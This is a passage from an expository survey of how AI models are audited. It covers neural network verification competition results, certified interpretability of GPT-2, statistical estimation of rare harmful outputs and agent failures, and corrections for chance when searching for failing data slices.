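A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes called leaves and gives one output for each. To compare two trees, a program only has to check the pairs of leaves that overlap within C, so trees with 20 and 10 leaves need at most 200 comparisons. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature. If the features can vary independently within C, the program can maximise each function separately.

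Wei and colleagues' mortgage case study used US lending data and assumed that experts had approved a decision tree for deciding applications. The candidate replacement was an additive model, and D was the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities of approval. The candidate's prediction exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debts took up more than 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, and an expert might well agree, but the candidate gave a lot of weight to the fact that they had requested a preapproval.

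The largest difference in the other direction depended on the size of C. When C held only the test applications, the worst case was an applicant with an income of $77,000 and a loan worth 95% of the property's value. When C also included somewhat similar applications, the worst case moved to an income of at most $28,500 and a loan of at least 100% of the value. The tree gave everyone in that leaf a 65.2% chance of approval, while the candidate's estimate fell as the finances got worse. An expert might prefer the candidate here, so Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of danger. A small deviation can also mislead, because the two models can share a mistake.

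### What current tools can handle

The annual competition for neural network verification gives the best picture of the field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026, the competition grew to 11 teams and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping limits like the one above with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding failures in 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

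| Network | Parameters | Property | Time per case | Proved | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | advice obeys one of ten rules | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | answer survives changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | answer survives small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
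| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | answer survives pixel changes of 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | answer survives pixel changes | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the cases undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply their internal values together, and these products are harder to bound than the outputs of the simple neurons in the example. The choice of cases also matters, because the transformer test set excluded those that a basic method could prove or an attack could break.

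Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but it incurred ten penalties elsewhere. Its transformer result is hard to check because those cases include hardly any known failures that would expose a false proof. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round every number, so an answer very close to the boundary can change from one computer to another. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

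The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Language models

In the competition's main language task, a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs do not cover that step. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

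Proofs about language models themselves cover only parts of small models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret what a layer of a language model computes. For GPT-2, a model from 2019, and several newer open models, they proved upper limits on how far a simplified network can differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. They handled each layer separately because the tools cannot yet carry limits through the whole model. In GPT-2's later layers, the proved limit rose, and attacks also found larger differences. The attack results show that the simplified networks do get worse in those layers, since the proved limit could have risen only because it was looser.

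*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2's attention heads, the parts that decide which earlier words to draw on. Earlier researchers had classed two of these heads together as ones that look for repeated words. On 60 unaltered sentences, one head behaved as expected in all 60 and the other in 36. Under small changes to the numbers that represent the words, the first head provably kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but the second did so in only one. These first-layer results are strict proofs. The results for deeper layers and for the whole model are weaker because they rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then enlarged by a safety factor. The certified changes were also only 3% to 7% as large as the change needed to reach the nearest different word, so no real rewording falls inside the region.

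Even with better tools, it would be impossible to prove that a prediction is stable in cases where it does change. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time.

### When the formal claim misses the harm

A certificate covers the specified region and property, and either may differ from what people care about. In a competition problem about robots recognising objects while their cameras move, the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In the sentence-sorting task, each region is a box around the numbers for some generated paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 failures may be impossible in practice.

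A proof can cover the right region and still not establish that the model is correct. Suppose the hospitals receive a certificate that no pixel change of up to 1/255 alters the fracture model's answer on any of the 10,000 test X-rays. The model could still be wrong on 60% of those from portable machines, because the certificate guarantees only that its answers are stable. A model that always answers "no fracture" would pass on every X-ray, however large the pixel changes. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only answers that are both correct and certified, but it is still an average over test cases, and next year's X-rays will not have certificates until someone runs the tool on them.

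The proof may also apply to a different network from the one in use. For example, the people who set the competition's object-detection problem replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification feasible.

These mismatches are smaller for models with a few inputs that have clear physical meanings. In one set of 12 competition problems, the task is to determine whether a safety condition holds for every controller state within fixed limits, not just near test cases. Each state consists of two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, proving that the condition holds in six and finding failures in the other six. Even these proofs assume that the equations for how the controlled system moves are accurate.

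## Statistical estimates of rare failures

Proofs about how large language models behave are infeasible, so their failure rates have to be estimated from tests. Ordinary testing works badly for rare failures because most tests never produce one.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from its intended uses. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Dorman and Gillman (2026) conclude in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent once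 a model is widely used.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a model's failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. They fine-tuned a language model to write code that compares secret passwords safely. The original and the fine-tuned model each typically produced no unsafe code in 2,000 runs, too few to show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Measuring both rates and confirming that it had helped took a few hundred thousand runs. They also cite an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no "misgrading" in 2,800 runs, which is still consistent with a rate of about 0.1%.

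### Success on every repeat

A failure rate that is acceptable for one run may be too high for a job that must succeed every time. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) with a 90% success rate will succeed on eight runs in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that this calculation assumes the runs are independent.

Some agent evaluations now count a task as reliably done only if the agent succeeds on every repeat. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. A run succeeded only if the company's records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes.

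| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5's success rate per run is about 9 percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but the share of tasks it completed on every run is 30 points higher. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, Claude Opus 5 would have completed only 0.03% of tasks on all 20 runs. It completed nearly half of the tasks on all 20 runs, so its failures must be concentrated on the remaining tasks, where it succeeded on about 36% of runs. A company that could tell in advance which tasks the agent does reliably could assign it only those. Even then, 20 successes in 20 runs of a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that task.

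*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent completed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this definition, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

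### Earlier work on rare events

Researchers had already faced this problem with other kinds of models. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues looked for catastrophic failures in agents, including simulated drivers, and used the failures of weaker agents to predict which starting conditions to test. In 2019 Webb and colleagues estimated how often random changes to an image would make a classifier fail. They used multilevel splitting, which defines a series of levels, each closer to failure than the last. If a tenth of the altered images reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on through six levels, the failure rate is one in a million, but each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the probability down in the same way for language models.

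Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs lead a language model to choose one particular next word. In their setting, the model always chooses the same word for the same input, so only the input is random. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get 9,999 harmless answers and one harmful one.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's **elicitation probability** as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, then

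P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few queries can account for most of this risk. Suppose a model receives a million queries, of which ten have an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest have a probability of one in a billion. On average, the ten produce 0.1 failures and the rest produce a total of 0.001. A test on 1,000 of these queries, chosen at random, has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The risk can also be high when no single query is dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

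To forecast the largest probabilities in a big deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

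The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

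The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. One likely reason for these large errors is that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and larger tests did give better forecasts.

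In most of these experiments, the behaviour was writing one specific sentence that contained the dangerous information. The probability of that sentence takes little compute to calculate and requires no sampled answers, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale word. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they note that this much sampling could take too much compute to be practical.

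### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a test can miss by taking only one answer per query. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
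|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% includes every query that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies with harmful requests. The columns differ in how the model chose words as well as in the number of answers. It always chose the most probable next word for the single answer, but chose words partly at random for the 10,000, as chatbots normally do.

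The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. A developer who expects few users might reasonably choose a different model from one who expects millions.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to 313 queries means generating and judging more than three million answers per model. **Importance sampling** needs far fewer. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer:

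estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model does.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 answers and the altered model once in five. In 500 answers, the altered model gives it about 100 times. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's true failure rate. If the tester had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

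Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for harmless questions to which a model might respond with flattery or invented facts. But each direct estimate came from 10,000 answers, so an estimate of one in 10,000 was based on about one harmful answer. Importance sampling also produced much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4, which were too low to check by direct sampling.

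### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose there are two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the original model. The altered model gives the first 20% of the time and the second once in 100,000 samples. In a set of 500 samples, the second answer will almost certainly not appear, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In about one of every 200 such sets, the second answer does appear. It then gets a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

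Reichherzer and colleagues observed errors of both kinds when they compared importance sampling with their own method. Their method alters the model so that it fails often, then measures the altered model's failure rate. It uses the probabilities of the sampled failures to work out how quickly the rate changes with the degree of alteration, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the original model. They had also measured 41 of the rates directly, and 37 of the method's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The method used about 1,000 judged answers per measurement.

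The table shows five of the 12 harder cases, in which a model writes a short program that can be unsafe in several ways. Coverage is the share of the original model's failures that also appeared in the altered model's sample. The other figures are the estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is ideal.

| Coverage | Importance sampling | Straight-line method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
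| 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

Importance sampling did well when coverage was high but was off by large factors when coverage was low. The straight-line method avoided the worst misses but was sometimes far off too. An auditor can't use coverage to choose between them, because calculating it requires the direct measurement that both methods are meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but both can be wrong in the same direction, as in the third row.

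Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that importance-sampling weights can look steady even when the sample has missed a whole kind of failure. They tested their own version of importance sampling on events whose probabilities they could calculate in another way, such as a small language model writing a particular unlikely word. For probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically accurate to within a factor of 15. Direct sampling would have needed hundreds of times as much computation, even after counting the training of the altered model that their method uses. For a more common event, with a probability of about 0.26%, their method needed about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling, so it is worth using only when failures are very rare.

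Another approach samples only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

### What the estimates assume

All these methods assume that the test queries resemble the ones that people will send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two sets differ, although they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. An estimate for one wording is also a poor guide to the risk from a topic, because the probability of a harmful answer can vary greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, in ways not meant to trick the tested model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the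 estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% in the most harmful rewording.

One proposed method is to estimate the risk for many queries and use the results to predict the highest risk in a new set. In a test on 7,725 rewordings of requests, predictions based on 30% of them were accurate for the rest. But the rewordings were split at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both parts. The test therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new kinds of request.

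The methods also assume that the judge is right, and a judge's mistakes matter much more when failures are rare. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the judge catches every one but also flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. The measured rate will be about 11 in 10,000, and ten out of every 11 flagged answers will be harmless. False alarms have an even larger effect on the share of queries with at least one harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per query, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag something for 63% of queries, even if the model never failed. False alarms are probably not the main reason for Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, because the same judge flagged something for only 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B. However, the false alarm rate could differ between the two models if it depends on how each one words its refusals.

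People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but finding the failures that a judge missed requires reading a huge number of unflagged ones. A program can sometimes replace the judge, as it did in the office tasks by checking the company's records. For harmful language, testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish.

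It is unclear whether the results carry over to the largest models. Jones and colleagues, many of whom worked at Anthropic, tested their forecasts on the company's commercial models, but the evidence for importance sampling comes from much smaller open models. This is because the methods require access to a model's weights or word probabilities, and checking the estimates takes huge numbers of samples. Outside auditors often lack the access that developers have to their own models.

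Long answers are another difficulty because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words, and small differences compound. If the original model gives each word in a 1,000-word answer a probability 1% higher than the altered model does, the weight is about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Agents that work for hours produce far longer outputs, and their rare failures may be the most harmful.

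### A probability for the worst case

Jones and colleagues' forecast combines worst-case and average-case evaluation by computing a probability over answers for each query and taking the maximum across queries. It is closely related to conditional value at risk, which is the mean within the worst fraction of cases, but it estimates the level at which that fraction begins.

A developer who knows roughly how likely a rare failure is can weigh that likelihood against the harm the failure would cause. Suppose an agent is estimated to delete a customer's data by mistake once in 10 million uses, and customers use it a million times a day. The developer should expect one such accident every ten days. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate is between one accident a day and one every hundred days. The developer can justify releasing the agent if one accident a day would be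 acceptable, but not if three or four a year would be too many. If the acceptable rate is somewhere in between, the estimate is too rough to decide.

Underestimates and overestimates also differ in how much harm they cause. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily. A developer can likewise plan for the upper end of the estimated range, then compare the forecast with incidents after release. These steps do not help with a kind of failure that nobody thought to define, because the judge must be told what to look for.

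## How far the results of a search can be trusted

A search for failing slices returns the slices with the highest measured error rates, which are usually high partly by chance. These rates therefore tend to be higher than the model's error rates on new cases of the same kind.

### The worst of 100 identical slices

Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% on each of 100 slices, and an auditor tests 50 separate cases from each. The average slice will have five errors, but the counts vary by chance. A slice the auditor named in advance has less than a 1% chance of having 11 or more errors, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 61%. On average, the worst slice has a measured error rate of about 22% and the best about 1%, a gap of about 21 points even though their true rates are the same. With 500 cases per slice, the worst measured rate would average about 13.5%.

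If researchers pick a group of patients because a drug seems to work unusually well on them, the estimated effect is too large on average, and an ordinary confidence interval misses the true effect too often. Medical statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes how it affects clinical trials.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the highest group result minus the lowest. The problem is greatest when there are many small groups. In a standard dataset on adults' incomes, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members. For one measure, the variance of the group results, they derive the size of the error:

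expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9/50, so the slices' error rates appear to vary with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. An auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Intervals around the result are usually found by recalculating it on random resamples of the data, but resampling adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. On the income data, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. Lum and colleagues worry that developers who trust the uncorrected figures will retrain a model to fix a difference that isn't there and make the model worse for everyone.

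### Correcting for the number of slices

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of slices. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 100 slices, the auditor tests each at 0.05%. In the example, a slice then needs 14 errors in 50 to count as a finding, instead of 10. This higher threshold makes the auditor miss more real failures. A slice with a true error rate of 20%, twice that of the others, would reach 14 errors only about 11% of the time.

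Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real differences. With 100 slices, it tests the strongest result at 0.05/100, the next at 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding. It ranks the slices from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. With L slices and a limit of q, it finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r/L, and reports the first r slices. With 100 slices and a limit of 10%, for example, at least five findings stand if the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.5% or less.

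The correction for multiple testing has to count every slice the auditor examined, including those left out of the report. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups, uses Holm's method and warns against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. It also notes that comparing every pair of groups requires a very large number of tests; 100 groups form 4,950 pairs.

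When a search covers millions of combinations, the correction may be so strict that almost nothing passes. The auditor can instead choose a slice using half of the data and measure it on the other half. In the example, the slice that showed 22% would then show 10% on average. Splitting the data leaves half as many cases for each step, but no correction is needed if the auditor tests only one slice. The second half also works only once, because if the auditor redefines the slice after a disappointing result and checks it on the same cases, those cases have become part of the search.

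*Chiseling* (2025) describes a way to get more out of the same data. The analyst starts with a broad region and decides how to shrink it by looking only at the data outside it. The data still inside are an unexamined random sample of the smaller region, so the analyst can use them to test it. If the test finds nothing, the analyst can shrink the region further.

These corrections matter for moderate differences in small slices, but they matter little for a failure as large as the fracture model's. With an average error rate of 6%, 500 randomly chosen X-rays would contain about 30 errors. The 500 portable ones contained 300, and no realistic search would find such a slice by luck.

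### Decoys and a held-out half

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines a correction for luck with a held-out check in a procedure called JANUS. The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test cases into a discovery half and a held-out half. For each property, JANUS takes the error rate on the discovery cases that have it and subtracts the error rate on those that don't.

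JANUS then creates decoys to find out how large a difference luck can produce. For each decoy, it takes a real property and shuffles the yes and no labels among the discovery cases. If 30 of 80 cases had the property, 30 still have the decoy, but they are random cases, so any difference in error rate is due to chance. With L real properties and K decoys, JANUS estimates the share of false findings at a given threshold as

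(L/K) × (number of decoys that reach the threshold) / (number of real properties that reach it)

Suppose there are ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and eight decoys show a difference of at least 25 points. Since 4% of the decoys reached that threshold by luck, about 0.4 of the ten properties should too, which is about 7% of the six that reached it. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It confirms a property that reaches the threshold only if the difference on the held-out half has the same direction and is at least 10 points, with enough cases on both sides.

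In a controlled test, Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions about tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. Half the questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and the other half needed three lookups in sequence. The model answered 102 correctly, and JANUS confirmed six patterns.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference, discovery half | Difference, held-out half |
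|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, question asked indirectly | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, asked indirectly, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

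The first five patterns all involve the long chain, so they are closer to one finding than to five. Repantis and colleagues had deliberately built in that difficulty, so the test shows that JANUS can recover a strong pattern from a list that contains it, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The three largest differences shrank on the held-out half and the three smallest grew, as one would expect if luck had affected the first measurement.

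JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on samples from two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly, and none of seven properties passed the discovery threshold. On LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents, it answered 56 of 115 correctly, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine still returned slices with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and up to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall.

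A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how such slices can mislead. On the discovery half, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points, but only one of these stood out from the decoys. Questions with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery half, but the difference was only 5 points on the held-out half.

### What JANUS misses

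The absence of findings on the benchmarks is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one real pattern was present in half of the cases and the error rate in the other half was 40%. To measure false reports, they also shuffled the errors, so that any pattern reported was false. The table compares JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% limit, followed by the same held-out check.

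| | Controlled test | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a true difference of 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| True difference that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time | 36 to 37 points | 36 to 37 points | 46 to 47 points |

A property that raised the error rate from 40% to 55% would matter to most users, and JANUS would miss it more than 90% of the time. Larger samples would help JANUS detect a difference of that size, but not a true difference below 10 points, because the held-out rule requires a measured difference of at least 10 points.

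Benjamini–Hochberg produced fewer false reports than JANUS in all three settings and confirmed the same six patterns. Stricter standard tests confirmed only two to four of them. Raising the number of decoys on LongBench v2 from 100 to 1,000 cut JANUS's rate of false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above Benjamini–Hochberg's. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is superior. An auditor can calculate exact p-values for yes-or-no properties, so the decoys seem to add little there, although the simulations did not measure whether Benjamini–Hochberg misses more real patterns.

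### Betting against a model

Many auditors have no fixed list of properties to test. They try some cases, follow up the failures and stop when they are convinced. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when auditors work this way. Suppose an auditor collects data in ten equal batches, tests a true claim at the 5% level on all the data so far after each batch, and stops at the first significant result. The auditor then has about a 19% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim. With no limit on the number of batches, the auditor is certain to reject it eventually.

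Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, compare two opposing hypotheses. The **model's hypothesis** is that no slice above a set prevalence has an accuracy below a set threshold. The **auditor's hypothesis** is that, within a set number of cases, the auditor will start choosing slices with accuracy below that threshold and will keep doing so.

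An auditor can test a claim about a model's accuracy by betting against it. Suppose a hospital supplier claims that its fracture model is right at least 80% of the time on every common kind of X-ray. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, picks a common kind of X-ray, bets the whole stake that the model's accuracy on it is below 80%, and then draws one such X-ray at random. The stake is multiplied by the probability of the result under a lower accuracy, here 50%, divided by its probability under 80%. A wrong answer therefore multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a right answer by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

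| Bet | Kind of X-ray | Model's answer | Stake after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | portable | wrong | 2.50 |
| 2 | children's | right | 1.56 |
| 3 | portable | wrong | 3.91 |
| 4 | portable | wrong | 9.77 |
| 5 | portable | right | 6.10 |
| 6 | portable | wrong | 15.26 |
| 7 | portable | wrong | 38.15 |

The auditor stops and rejects the supplier's claim when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, which the stake reaches on the seventh bet.

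If the model's accuracy on the chosen kind of X-ray is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5, which is 1. If its accuracy is higher, the average is below 1. So if the claim is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, whichever kind of X-ray the auditor picks. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains a theorem that nobody can turn a fair game into a favourable one by choosing when to quit. An auditor who could reach 20 more than one time in 20, and quit there each time, would finish with an average above the original 1, which the theorem rules out. The chance of ever reaching 20 against a true claim is therefore at most 5%, however long the auditor continues and whatever makes them stop.

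This works only if the auditor commits to each bet before seeing the answer, as in the step-by-step protocol in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). The auditor must also draw cases at random from the chosen slice. Zhou and colleagues point out that auditors who write their own test cases may be betting on a slice that is rarer than they think.

The auditor can improve the basic bet in two ways. The first is to adjust the assumed failure rate in light of earlier results, which makes the stake grow faster. The second is to divide the initial stake among bets that begin at different times, so that losses made while the auditor is still learning where the model fails do not use up the whole stake.

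Taken literally, the supplier's claim is false for most models, because it also covers sets of inputs assembled from the model's own errors. With a minimum prevalence of 5%, an average error rate just over 1% is enough to refute it. The test is still informative because an auditor who has to bet in advance can win only by predicting where the model fails. Winning refutes the claim as a whole but does not prove which slice is at fault, since the winnings may come from several slices.

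### When a model passes

If the auditor loses money, either the model is good or the auditor is bad at finding failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second series of bets to test the auditor's hypothesis, with a stake that grows when the model is right. With the same threshold of 80% and an assumed accuracy of 95%, each right answer multiplies this stake by about 1.19 and each wrong one by 0.25. The stake takes 18 right answers in a row to reach 20, and one wrong answer cancels about eight right ones. These bets start only after the auditor has used all the agreed cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could usefully start sooner, because the auditor might still find the failure with the last case.

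When the second stake reaches 20, the model has passed this auditor's search. That certifies the model in general only if the auditor is strong enough that, whenever a failing slice exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on slices below the threshold. For such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the agreed number of cases grows. This result is about the limit, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether 40 or 4,000 cases would be enough. Unlike a certificate, a pass depends on the auditor, and one who never thought of portable machines could easily pass the fracture model.

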